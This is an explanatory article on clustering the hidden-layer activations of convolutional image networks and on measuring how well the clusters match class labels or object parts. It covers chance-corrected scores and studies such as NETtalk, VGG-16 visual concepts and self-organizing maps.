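# Clustering the hidden-layer activations of convolutional networks and testing whether the clusters match input classes

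## Activation vectors, clustering and the comparison with labels

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cat" or "fireboat". A convolutional neural network does this in a sequence of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on the results. The first layer receives pixels, and the last produces a score for every category. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and their outputs are called activations. Nothing indicates what each activation represents, so a person who reads several thousand of them learns nothing about the picture.

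Clustering is one way to look for order in these lists. A researcher runs many images through a trained network, records the activations of one hidden layer, and uses an algorithm to group similar lists. If a limited set of patterns recurs, each group should represent one pattern, and the researcher can look for what its images have in common. Class is the obvious candidate, because the dataset already labels every image by class and the comparison needs no human judgement. A close match would suggest that the network passes through a small number of recognisable internal states on its way to an answer. Whether the match supports that conclusion depends a good deal on how the researcher made the lists, formed the groups and scored the match.

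### What a convolutional layer produces

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. At each position a filter multiplies the numbers under it by its weights and adds up the results. Most networks then replace negative sums with zero. For position $(x,y)$ and filter $c$ the output is

$$h_{x,y,c}=\max\Big(0,\; b_c+\sum_{i,j,m} w_{c,i,j,m}\,u_{x+i,\,y+j,\,m}\Big)$$

where $u$ is the layer's input, $w$ holds the filter's weights and $b_c$ is a constant. The map of one filter's outputs is a channel. For one image, then, the layer produces a block of numbers with a height $H$, a width $W$ and a depth of $C$ channels.

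Clustering algorithms work on vectors, so the researcher has to turn this block into one or more of them. VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, gives a concrete case. Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, trained it on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the eighth convolutional layer produces 512 channels, each a map of 4 by 4. Three kinds of activation vector are in common use:

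| Activation vector | Number per image | Length | What a code describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole layer, flattened | 1 | 8,192 | The image, including where things are |
| One average or maximum per channel | 1 | 512 | The image, without positions |
| The channel values at one location | 16 | 512 | A patch of the image |

A code here means a cluster of similar activation vectors, identified by its index or its centre. Flattening a layer's activations into one vector keeps every number, so the same dog can give quite different vectors on the left and right of the picture. Averaging each channel over all locations removes that difference and any information about layout. The values of all channels at one location form a local activation vector, which depends only on the part of the image that can influence that location. That part is a small patch in early layers but may cover most of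 the picture in late ones.

The choice of activation vector matters when clusters are compared with class labels, because a label belongs to a whole image and a patch only inherits it. A patch of sea from a photograph of a fireboat is labelled "fireboat", though it would look the same in a photograph of a sea lion. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) ran one million images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, through the network InceptionV1 and took one local activation vector from a random location in each. It then laid the vectors out on a plane using UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. In a middle layer, the regions corresponded to eyes, fur, water, or the ground under an animal's feet, and many classes shared them. One region, of windows, contributed to the score for "fireboat" but even more to the score for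 "streetcar". The regions lined up closely with the output classes only in the last layers. A middle-layer cluster may therefore represent windows well even if its members come from thirty classes.

### Clustering vectors or clustering channels

Some studies cluster parts of the network, such as channels, instead of its responses to images. In a table of activations with one row per image or patch and one column per channel, clustering the rows groups inputs that produce similar responses, and these groups are codes in the sense used here. Channels that respond to the same inputs are grouped by clustering the columns instead. These channel groups don't directly show which images belong together, and an image doesn't belong to any single one of them.

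Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, described every image, neuron and input pixel by its strength on the same short list of hidden factors. They put the activations of layer $j$ into a matrix $A_j$, with one row per neuron and one column per image, and approximated it as a product of non-negative matrices, $A_j\approx O_jF$. $O_j$ holds the factor strengths of the neurons and $F$ those of the images. A second set of products, with the same $F$, approximates the pixels. They applied the method to ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and named the factors after the classes of the images with the highest strengths. An image can score high on several factors, so the method describes it as a mixture of factors rather than assigning it to a single group.

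### K-means and its alternatives

K-means is the most popular way to form codes. The researcher fixes a number $k$, and the algorithm searches for $k$ cluster centres that make the total squared distance from the vectors to their centres small:

$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i-\mu_{z(i)}\rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is an activation vector, $z(i)$ the index of its cluster and $\mu_{z(i)}$ the centre of that cluster. The procedure has four steps.

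1. Choose $k$ starting centres, for instance $k$ of the vectors at random.
2. Put each vector in the cluster with the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the mean of the vectors in its cluster.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes cluster, or until a set number of rounds has passed.

For example, k-means can be run on the numbers 1, 2, 9 and 10 with $k=2$ and starting centres at 1 and 2. In the first round, 1 forms one cluster and 2, 9 and 10 form the other, so the centres move to 1 and 7. Now 2 is closer to 1 than to 7, so it changes cluster. The centres move to 1.5 and 9.5, and nothing changes after that. The procedure settles because neither reassigning points nor moving centres can increase $J$. It can still settle on a poor solution, and different starting centres may give different codes. A variant called k-means++ chooses the starting centres more carefully. Once the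 centres are fixed, a new image receives the code of the nearest centre, with no further fitting.

This procedure computes distance by summing squared differences over all channels, so a few channels with large values can determine the clusters on their own, even if they have little to do with the class.

K-means also returns $k$ clusters when the data contain no groups. For example, if a thousand points are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and $k=4$, the algorithm cuts the line into four equal pieces with centres near 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. No gap separates the pieces, and with $k=5$ the cuts would fall elsewhere. If the points left of the middle are labelled "cat" and the others "dog", each of the four clusters still contains only one class.

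The alternatives differ mainly in what they assume about a group:

- K-medians minimises absolute instead of squared differences, so outliers matter less.
- Fuzzy c-means gives each vector a degree of membership in several clusters.
- Hierarchical clustering merges or splits clusters step by step and produces a tree.
- Spectral clustering groups vectors using the eigenvectors of a matrix of similarities.
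- X-means extends k-means with a rule for choosing $k$.
- A self-organizing map arranges its centres on a grid and keeps neighbours on the grid similar.
- Density methods look for crowded regions with emptier space between them.

Researchers were clustering hidden activations before modern image networks existed. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) built NETtalk, a network with one hidden layer of 80 units, which read seven letters at a time and produced the speech sound for the middle one. They averaged the hidden activations for every pairing of a letter with a sound, which gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers, and arranged these in a tree by hierarchical clustering. Vowels and consonants separated completely. The vowels then divided by letter, while the consonants grouped more by similarity of sound. Three networks with different random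 starting weights gave the same hierarchies, apart from details, although their final weights were completely different. Researchers later applied similar methods to image networks. Andrej Karpathy's "CNN codes" display arranged whole images by their activations, and the 2019 activation atlas combined that idea with synthetic pictures of what each averaged vector represents. According to Potgieter and colleagues, Caron and colleagues made clustering part of training by alternating between running k-means on a network's activations and training the network to predict the resulting cluster indices.

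### The count table and the measures built on it

Sejnowski and Rosenberg could read their result off a tree with 79 leaves. With thousands of images the comparison needs a number, and the usual numbers all start from a count table, which records how often each code occurs with each class label. Write $a_{cj}$ for the number of items of class $c$ in cluster $j$, $n_j$ for the size of cluster $j$, $m_c$ for the size of class $c$, and $N$ for the total. Suppose 100 images, half of them cats and half dogs, fall into three clusters:

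| Cluster | Cats | Dogs | Share of the most common class | Remaining uncertainty about the class (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| B | 5 | 25 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| C | 5 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Purity is the share of items that belong to the most common class of their cluster:

$$\text{purity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_j \max_c a_{cj}=\frac{40+25+15}{100}=0.80$$

Homogeneity starts from entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, defined homogeneity as the share of the uncertainty about the class that disappears once the cluster is known. With $Y$ for the class label and $K$ for the cluster,

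$$h=1-\frac{H(Y|K)}{H(Y)},\qquad H(Y)=-\sum_c \frac{m_c}{N}\log_2\frac{m_c}{N},\qquad H(Y|K)=-\sum_{c,j}\frac{a_{cj}}{N}\log_2\frac{a_{cj}}{n_j}$$

If only one class exists, $h$ is 1 by definition. In the example, $H(Y)$ is 1 bit, since cats and dogs are equally common. The average remaining uncertainty is $0.5\times0.72+0.3\times0.65+0.2\times0.81\approx0.72$ bits, so homogeneity is only about 0.28.

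Both figures are correct, but they are on different scales. Purity cannot fall below the share of the largest class, here 0.50, so a purity of 0.80 is only 0.30 above the minimum. With 90 cats and 10 dogs, a single cluster containing all of them would have a purity of 0.90 and a homogeneity of zero. Entropy also falls slowly as a cluster becomes more uniform. A cluster with four cats to every dog still has an entropy of about 0.72 bits.

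Purity depends only on the most common class in each cluster. A cluster of three cats and two dogs adds as much to purity as a cluster of three cats, a dog and a horse, though the second is more mixed. Measures that first match each class with its best cluster have a related weakness. Rosenberg and Hirschberg constructed two clusterings in which the best cluster for every class had a precision and recall of 0.6. Their combined measure, which accounts for all the items in every cluster, was 0.14 for one clustering and 0.39 for the other.

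That combined measure needs a second ingredient. Completeness is high when the members of a class sit together in one cluster:

$$c=1-\frac{H(K|Y)}{H(K)}$$

Completeness is about 0.19 in the example, because the dogs are split between B and C and some images of both classes are in the wrong clusters. A single cluster for all images has perfect completeness and no homogeneity (unless there is only one class), and one cluster per image has the reverse. The unweighted V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two scores, $2hc/(h+c)$, or 0.23 here. For hidden layers, low completeness does not necessarily mean that the codes are poor. A network may well produce one code for a dog's face and another for a dog running across a field, and both are informative about the class if only dog images produce them.

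### How much of a match comes from chance

Purity tends to rise with the number of clusters, and it does so even when the clusters mean nothing. Take 10 cats and 10 dogs and pair them at random into 10 clusters of two. A given cat has 19 possible partners, 10 of them dogs, so a pair is mixed with probability 10/19. Mixed pairs have a purity of one half and the others a purity of 1, which gives an expected purity of $1-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{10}{19}\approx0.74$. The same calculation for other equal-sized random divisions of the 20 animals gives:

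| Number of random clusters | Animals in each | Expected purity | Expected homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Using homogeneity does not avoid this problem. Ten random pairs have an average homogeneity of 0.47, well above the 0.28 of the three clusters in the earlier example, even though those clusters have some relation to cats and dogs.

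Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, used simulation to measure how chance scores change with the number of clusters. They fixed a "true" grouping of the data, generated 10,000 random clusterings for each number of clusters, and averaged the scores. Normalised mutual information rose steadily with the number of clusters, most visibly when there were few data points per cluster. They point out that, on such a measure, a random clustering with seven clusters is more likely to outscore one with three than the reverse. Mutual information, $I=H(Y)-H(Y|K)$, is the amount by which knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the class, so homogeneity is $I/H(Y)$ and completeness is $I/H(K)$. The V-measure then equals $2I/(H(Y)+H(K))$, one of the normalised forms of mutual information. The score that chance alone produces rises with the number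 of clusters, although Rosenberg and Hirschberg had described their scores as independent of the number of clusters and the size of the dataset. Their description is true of the range, which is always 0 to 1.

The remedy is to subtract what chance would give. Adjusted mutual information has the form

$$\text{AMI}=\frac{I-E[I]}{M-E[I]}$$

where $E[I]$ is the expected mutual information of a random clustering and $M$ is an upper value that brings a perfect match to 1, such as the mean of the two entropies. "Random" needs a definition, and Vinh and colleagues used the permutation model: keep the size of every cluster and every class as it is, and shuffle which items go where. The number of items $n$ that class $c$ and cluster $j$ then share follows the hypergeometric distribution, the one that describes drawing cards without putting them back, and the expectation has an exact formula:

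$$E[I]=\sum_{c,j}\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{n}{N}\log_2\!\frac{Nn}{m_c\,n_j}\cdot\frac{\binom{n_j}{n}\binom{N-n_j}{m_c-n}}{\binom{N}{m_c}}$$

For the three clusters of cats and dogs, $E[I]$ is only about 0.015 bits, because dividing 100 images into three clusters produces little agreement with the labels by chance. The AMI is about 0.22. For the random pairs, $E[I]$ is 0.47 bits and the AMI averages zero.

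The adjusted Rand index applies the same correction to a count of pairs. The plain Rand index is the share of all item pairs that are either together in both the labels and the clusters or apart in both. After correction, the example scores about 0.27. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016), in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, described when to use each of the two adjusted measures as an open problem and noted that users often report both.

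The formula alone is not enough for local activation vectors, because the 16 patches of one image share a label and often look alike, so they are not independent. Shuffling labels patch by patch makes chance matches look rarer than they are. Shuffling the labels of whole images and recomputing the score each time gives a fairer baseline. Taking a single location per image, as the activation atlas did, avoids this problem.

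Look-up prediction deals with chance in another way. It guesses an image's class from its codes and the count table alone. With one code per image, the guess is the most common class in that code's cluster: cat for A, dog for B and C. On the images that filled the table, the accuracy of this guess is exactly the purity. The informative test uses new images. The ten random pairs would score 0.74 on their own 20 animals, but only about 0.50 on new animals that landed in the clusters at random. When an image has several local codes, a researcher can add up their evidence:

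$$\hat y=\arg\max_c\Big[\log\frac{m_c}{N}+\sum_{p}\log\frac{a_{c\,z(p)}}{m_c}\Big]$$

The sum runs over the patches $p$ of the image, $z(p)$ is the code of patch $p$, and a small constant added to each count prevents the logarithm of zero. The rule treats patches as independent given the class, but overlapping patches are not, so its accuracy is a lower limit on the accuracy achievable from the codes. The baseline is the share of test images in the largest class.

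A researcher can also skip the algorithm and treat the classes themselves as the clusters. Potgieter and colleagues call this class-based clustering, and describe the Davies–Bouldin index as a way to judge it:

$$\text{DBI}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max_{j\neq i}\frac{d_i+d_j}{d(\mu_i,\mu_j)}$$

Here $d_i$ is the average distance within class $i$, and $d(\mu_i,\mu_j)$ is the distance between the centres of classes $i$ and $j$. Low values of the index mean that the classes are compact and far apart. The index doesn't require a count table, but it summarises each class by one centre, so a class made up of two tight groups that are far apart gets a bad score.

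Any of the count-based measures can use the network's predicted class instead of the class label. The measure then shows how closely the clusters match the network's output rather than the dataset's labels. The two tables of counts differ on the images that the network misclassifies.

### Four claims that a match might support

Researchers who find a good match can mean several things by it, and the evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

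The weakest claim is that the codes carry information about the class. To establish this, it is enough that a look-up prediction is more accurate on new images than always guessing the largest class, or that an adjusted score is clearly above zero. The claim is only about correlation and is easy to satisfy. Clusters of average pixel colour would probably pass too, because photographs of ships contain a lot of blue.

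A match between clusters and labels does not establish that the activations form separate groups. The evenly spaced points on a line had no gaps, yet clustering divided them into four clusters, each with a single class. In such a case the codes divide a continuous range into convenient segments, and a different $k$ would have given a different and equally valid division. NETtalk's tree does not settle the question either, because Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the activations for each letter-to-sound pair before clustering, which hides how far individual inputs scatter and whether they overlap. The evidence has to come from the distribution of the activations themselves, for instance through measures of density or topology. Conversely, activations may form clear groups that follow the background or the camera angle and cut across the classes.

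Inputs have structure of their own, which a hidden layer can pass on without having learned anything about classes, so a match between clusters and classes need not come from training, though people often assume it does. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, an early second analysis of NETtalk, reports that the vowels grouped by vowel height and place of articulation (how the mouth forms them), even though the encoding of the sounds contained no such features. Further work showed that place of articulation, and to some extent vowel height, was already largely present in the simple correspondence between vowel sounds and their spellings. The agreement among Sejnowski and Rosenberg's three networks does not settle whether training produced the match, since all three learned from the same words. A more useful test compares the trained network with the same network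 before training, with raw pixels, or with a network trained on shuffled labels. Choices in training can alter the clusters. Potgieter and colleagues found that image networks trained with batch normalisation, a step that rescales each channel to a learned mean and spread, tended to have better clustering characteristics than networks trained without it. Both sets of networks were trained, however, so the comparison does not show how much of the match an untrained network would produce.

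The strongest claim is that the network uses the codes, meaning that its answer depends on which code an image falls into. A layer can contain information that has no effect on the output. Suppose a channel varies strongly with background brightness, in a dataset where cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. K-means will split the images along that channel, and the codes will match the labels. But if the next layer gives the channel a weight of zero, removing it would not change how the network classifies any image. The activation atlas comes closer to testing whether the network uses this information, because it estimates how much each activation vector $h$ raises the score of a class. It does this by multiplying $h$ with the gradient of that score, the rate at which the score changes as each activation grows. This is a linear approximation, and in the atlas study, the values in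 early layers were very small and the top classes fairly arbitrary. Direct evidence requires an intervention, such as changing an activation or an input and checking whether the output changes. In the atlas study's example of changing an input, adding a picture of a baseball can change the network's answer from "grey whale" to "great white shark", and the map of activations helped explain why.

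## Clusters in VGG-16 that match object parts

Middle layers of an image network respond to patches of the image, so their codes may match object parts, such as wheels and windows, better than whole classes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) tested this idea on VGG-16 in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*. Researchers at the time usually examined filters individually, collecting the patches that activated each one most and naming what they had in common. Neuroscientists had long debated whether a single cell or a pattern of activity across many cells represents a thing, and Wang and colleagues proposed that populations of filters represent object parts. If so, a wheel produces a typical pattern across all the channels at one location. The local activation vectors of different wheels should lie close together, and a clustering algorithm should find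 them without part labels.

### Building the clusters

The images came from PASCAL3D+, a dataset that marks the positions of certain points on objects, and showed six kinds of vehicle. The network had already learned to classify ImageNet. Wang and colleagues treated each kind of vehicle separately:

1. Crop every image to the vehicle and resize it so that the shorter side has 224 pixels.
2. Run the crops through the network and take local activation vectors from random locations in a pooling layer, a layer that shrinks each channel. The main results use the fourth pooling layer, which has 512 channels.
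3. Divide each vector by its length, so that all vectors have length 1.
4. Run k-means++ with $k$ equal to the number of filters in the layer.
5. Merge clusters greedily.

*Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a longer account by the same group, gives the merging rule. It applies the Davies–Bouldin index to one cluster at a time, so a high value means that another cluster is close, relative to the spread of both. The algorithm ranks the clusters by this value and merges them until the index falls below a threshold. This left 176 clusters for cars and between 201 and 257 for each of the other vehicles. The paper calls each cluster a visual concept.

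Wang and colleagues describe the third step as critical for the clusters, and suggest that the direction of an activation vector, rather than its length, carries the visual information.

### Turning a cluster into a part detector

When a cluster is used as a part detector, a patch counts as a detection if the distance between its vector and the cluster's centre is below a threshold. If several neighbouring patches meet the threshold, only the one whose vector is closest to the cluster's centre counts. A detection is correct if it lies within 56 pixels of the part's annotated position.

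A strict threshold gives few false detections but misses many parts, and a loose one does the reverse. Average precision summarises all thresholds in one number, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Suppose a detector ranks four patches as wheel, wheel, door, wheel, and the images contain three wheels. The share of correct detections is 1 at the first wheel, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, so the average precision is the mean of these values, about 0.92.

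Only the order of the patches matters for this score, which makes the comparison with single filters easier to interpret. For a vector $f$ of length 1,

$$\lVert f-\mu\rVert^2 = 1+\lVert\mu\rVert^2-2\,\mu\cdot f$$

so ranking patches by their distance to $\mu$ is the same as ranking them by $\mu\cdot f$, a weighted sum of the 512 channels. A single filter is the case in which one channel has all the weight. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that learns its weights from labelled parts. The experiment therefore compares three ways of choosing the weights: one channel at a time, by clustering, or with the help of labels.

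PASCAL3D+ alone was a poor basis for this test. It marks only about ten keypoints per vehicle, and cars had seven after Wang and colleagues merged near-duplicates such as left and right headlights. Most of the 176 car clusters therefore had nothing to match, and a cluster that found every car door would have looked like a failure. To address this, Wang and colleagues created ImageNetPart, a dataset of about 10,000 images annotated with parts that cover most of each vehicle, including 35 for cars and 17 for aeroplanes. They defined each part as one visual pattern, so the list for cars includes "front bumper and ground" and a windscreen edge that slopes from top left to bottom right. These definitions follow the appearance of a patch more closely than everyday part names would, which makes it easier for clusters to match them.

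### Single filters, clusters and a supervised classifier

For each keypoint the authors report the best single filter and the best cluster. The table gives the mean over keypoints:

| Vehicle | Keypoints | Best single filter | Best cluster | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 7 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Motorbike | 4 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Bicycle | 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Bus | 6 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
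| Aeroplane | 5 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Train | 5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.49 |

Clusters outperform single filters for every vehicle, and they also do so on the new part annotations (0.53 against 0.36 for cars). The gain varies by part. For car wheels, a single filter scores 0.86 and the best cluster only 0.92. For headlights, the filter scores 0.38, the cluster 0.41 and the supervised classifier 0.76. For rear windows, the best filter is slightly better than the best cluster.

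The supervised classifier is better evidence for the population hypothesis than the clusters are, because its scores show that weighted sums of many channels separate parts that no single channel separates well. Clustering closes only about a third of the gap between filter and classifier for cars, half for motorbikes and less than a sixth for aeroplanes. The clusters also had an advantage over the filters, because they were fitted to images of one type of vehicle, while the network had learned its filters for a thousand classes.

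Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, ran a similar test on AlexNet, an older network with five convolutional layers, using 105 parts from 16 object classes. In the last convolutional layer, the best single filter for each part had an average detection score of 0.19. The best combination their search found averaged 0.24, with about 19 filters per part. They pooled the filters' detections instead of adding up their activations, so a combination could cover several appearances of a part but could not capture a joint pattern. For people's heads, one filter did as well as any combination, but some other parts needed several. Only 34 of the 105 parts passed a threshold of 0.30 with either a single filter or a combination, even though the test used images from the network's training set and an extra trained step that corrected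 the position and size of each detection.

### How alike the patches look

Wang and colleagues also judged the clusters by eye and estimated that roughly 70% were visually tight, meaning that their patches looked alike, compared with roughly 30% of the filters. To support the comparison, they averaged the 500 best patches for each of several clusters and filters, and the cluster averages were sharper. The percentages are their own rough impression, made without independent raters or a fixed criterion. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues asked annotators to name what the top patches of AlexNet filters had in common. An average of 7% of the filters per object class corresponded to a part, and about another 10% to something else, such as a colour.

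Later researchers used a task instead of impressions of this kind. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants nine images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Participants then had to pick the correct image in a test, and the neuron's score was the share who succeeded. The same procedure would work for clusters, with near and distant patches replacing the strongly and weakly activating images.

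The search for distributed patterns has since moved largely to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. K-means is the extreme case, in which a single centre represents each vector. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested how interpretable such directions are in vision transformers, a newer type of image network. They gave a language model captions of the patches that activated a direction and asked it to name the common concept. A language model then used that concept to predict how strongly other patches would activate the direction. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, and they validated the method in a user study. Standard measures, including sparsity and reconstruction error, correlated neither with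 this score nor with one another. People may likewise see nothing in common among the patches in a compact cluster, so it is still necessary to ask them even when the Davies–Bouldin index is good.

### What choosing the best cluster does to the score

Wang and colleagues chose the best cluster for each keypoint by average precision and then reported that same score. As the highest of 176 noisy scores, it is likely to be somewhat too high. This bias does not explain why clusters scored higher than single filters, because the best filter was chosen from a larger pool of 512. It does make $k$ harder to choose, because more clusters also means more candidates. Without merging, the mean score for cars rose from 0.40 with 64 clusters to 0.45 with 256 and 0.48 with 512, and part of that rise may come from the larger number of candidates.

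The procedure can also give a good cluster a low score. Suppose a cluster responds only to windows, responds equally well to side windows and front windows, and the images contain 100 of each. As a detector of side windows, it is wrong about half the time at any threshold, so its average precision is only about 0.5. The procedure also leaves out most clusters. With 35 car parts, it can select at most 35 of the 176 clusters, and the result doesn't show what the rest respond to.

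The paper therefore reversed the question and tested which parts each cluster detects. It first scored every cluster on its single best part, then on its best set of two, three or four parts, with a penalty if the cluster missed any part in the set. Scores rose considerably. Most clusters suited one to three parts, and the parts that shared a cluster usually looked alike, such as side windows and front windows, or the lower edge of the car's side and the front bumper, each with a strip of ground. Many of the clusters that still scored badly represented background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes or the tracks and trees beside trains. A few had no clear meaning, which the paper suggests may be due to limitations of the clustering algorithm and of the network's features.

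Some of the rise in scores would occur for any cluster, because there are 59,500 ways to choose two to four parts out of 35, and a larger set makes a random detection more likely to be correct. The histograms of scores would be easier to interpret alongside scores calculated the same way for random groups of patches.

Conversely, several clusters usually respond to different regions of the same part. Wang and colleagues' 2017 paper therefore selected 45 clusters for each part and learned where each one usually occurs relative to the part's centre, so that a wheel can count as evidence for a window some distance away. The original criterion used a circle with a radius of 56 pixels, which covers about a fifth of a square crop. The new one was stricter and required the predicted box to overlap the annotated one by at least half. With the scale of the vehicle known, the best single cluster averaged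 0.31 and the 45 clusters together averaged 0.60. With the scale unknown, the figures were 0.16 and 0.53, and a detection network trained on the same parts reached 0.56. A part therefore corresponds much better to an arrangement of clusters than to any single cluster, although the combination was trained with part labels and so was no longer unsupervised.

### One class, many classes and single images

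None of these scores can show whether codes map onto classes. If every image shows a car, the count table has only one class, so purity and homogeneity are both 1 even for random clusters. Comparing the six sets of clusters does not help, because the researchers built the car set from cars alone, so its clusters occur only with cars. The car and bus sets may both contain the same wheel pattern under different indices. To test whether clusters match classes, a researcher has to cluster the activation vectors of several classes together.

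In *Few-shot Learning by Exploiting Visual Concepts within CNNs*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2017) clustered vectors pooled from several categories of vehicles and other objects, sometimes with only five images per category. The vectors came from a network that had never been trained on those categories, yet many of the clusters occurred mainly in one or two of them. They illustrate this with the distributions of three clusters over six categories, but give no overall figure for how common it is. The result suggests that clusters can favor particular categories wherever those categories have parts of their own, even if the network has not learned to distinguish those categories.

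Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann measured how much class information such clusters carry. In 2017, in *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning*, they clustered patterns from several layers of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. They first split the last convolutional layer's output for each image into a few non-negative maps and cut out the regions where these maps were strongest. Each region went through the network again, and the average of every channel at five depths gave a vector of 1,472 numbers. A clustering method that also learns a compressed version of the vectors, here with 32 numbers, assigned each region to a cluster. The image's description was then a count of how many of its regions fell into each cluster. A classifier trained on these counts gave the following accuracy on new images:

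| Input to the classifier | Six classes of road scene | 196 car models |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster counts alone | 81.9% | 57.2% |
| VGG-19 features | 85.2% | 62.5% |
| Both | 91.5% | 73.2% |

Guessing would give about 17% accuracy for six equally common classes and 0.5% for 196, so the counts are highly informative. It is less clear how much of this is due to the clusters, since the study does not include a classifier trained directly on the 1,472 averages. Combining the counts with VGG-19's final features improved accuracy, so the counts contain information that those features lack, perhaps because the counts describe small regions separately and draw on early layers. The gain was smaller with three stronger networks, all ResNets, where adding the counts raised accuracy on the six classes by less than one percentage point.

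*Clustering for Explainability* (Lambert, Soni and colleagues, 2024) clustered the 2,048 channels in the last layer of a ResNet-50 instead of its activation vectors. It did this separately for each image, without comparing images. Channels active in the same places form a group, and the sum of their maps highlights a region of the image. For a garbage truck, three of the five groups highlighted the chassis, the driver's compartment and the container. The paper also measured how the predicted probability changed when a group's channels were set to zero.

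Across 11 ImageNet classes, k-means with five groups had a mean silhouette score of 0.64. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when items are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. It fell from 0.75 with three groups to 0.52 with nine, and Lambert and colleagues chose five arbitrarily. The second group in one image has no fixed counterpart in another, so these groups cannot be used to fill a count table. They acknowledge that the method ignores relationships across images and suggest clustering within a class as future work. Wang and colleagues had started with that approach in 2015.

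## Self-organizing maps trained on four ImageNet networks

In *Analysis of functional neural codes of deep learning models* (2022, revised 2023), Lee and Vijayan pooled images of many classes instead of clustering within a class. They studied four standard ImageNet classifiers: ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG19 and DenseNet121. They use "functional code" to mean a recurring pattern of hidden-layer activity that may underlie the network's decision.

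Lee and Vijayan assume that many inputs share one such code, that a new image usually produces a code other images have already produced, and that inputs with the same code in one layer may have different codes in another. For example, a fire engine and a red sports car might share a code in an early layer but not in a later one. If this is right, activation vectors should form groups, and Lee and Vijayan say that ungrouped vectors would refute the idea.

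### From a layer to a position on a map

Lee and Vijayan reduced every channel to its maximum, mean, standard deviation and centre of mass. The centre of mass is the average position of the channel's activity, weighted by its strength:

$$(\bar x_c,\bar y_c)=\frac{\sum_{x,y}(x,y)\,h_{x,y,c}}{\sum_{x,y}h_{x,y,c}}$$

The statistics keep only a little of the layout that plain channel averages lose. For example, a channel that responds equally at the left and right edges has its centre of mass in the middle, where it may not respond at all. For a layer with 512 channels, the statistics give each image an activation vector of between two and three thousand numbers. Object and background both contribute to this vector. A later method by the same authors avoids this by taking codes from object regions.

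They clustered these vectors with a self-organizing map. The map is a grid of units, here 20 by 20, and each unit $u$ has a weight vector $w_u$ of the same length as the activation vectors. The weight vector serves as the unit's cluster centre. For an input $x$, the best matching unit $b$ is the one whose weight vector is closest to $x$, and its index is the image's code. Training shows the map one input at a time and moves the weight vectors towards it:

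$$w_u \leftarrow w_u+\alpha\,\theta(u,b)\,(x-w_u)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The neighbourhood factor $\theta(u,b)$ is largest for the best matching unit and falls with distance from it on the grid. For example, suppose three units in a row have weights 2, 5 and 8, the input is 9 and the learning rate is 0.5. The third unit matches best, and with a factor of 1 it moves to 8.5. Its neighbour, with a factor of 0.5, moves from 5 to 6. The first unit, with a factor of 0, stays at 2. Because neighbours move toward the same inputs, units that are close on the grid end up with similar weights. If the factor is 0 for every unit except the best match, the procedure becomes a form of k-means that processes one input at a time.

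In Lee and Vijayan's printed equation, the factor depends only on the input and the best matching unit. Every unit would then move the same fraction of the way towards each input, so the differences between units would shrink at every step and all 400 would end up identical. Their text describes updates that weaken with distance from the best matching unit, as in the standard rule, so the equation probably contains a notation error.

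They trained 16 maps, one for each of four blocks of layers in each network. Training each map used 50,000 images and no class labels.

### Shared codes and popular units

The 2022 abstract reports that hidden-layer activity maps onto a finite number of patterns. A map with 400 units guarantees this because it assigns every image to one of those units. The 50,000 images average 125 per unit, and at most 399 of them can have a unit to themselves. Vectors of random noise would also have to share codes. The condition Lee and Vijayan set for rejecting their idea therefore cannot occur with this method, so shared codes are not evidence for their idea.

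They also found that some units matched far more of the networks' images than others. If every unit were equally likely to match an image, the number of images per unit would have a standard deviation of about 11, and nearly all units would match between 90 and 160 images. Strongly unequal counts show that the images are not spread evenly over the map.

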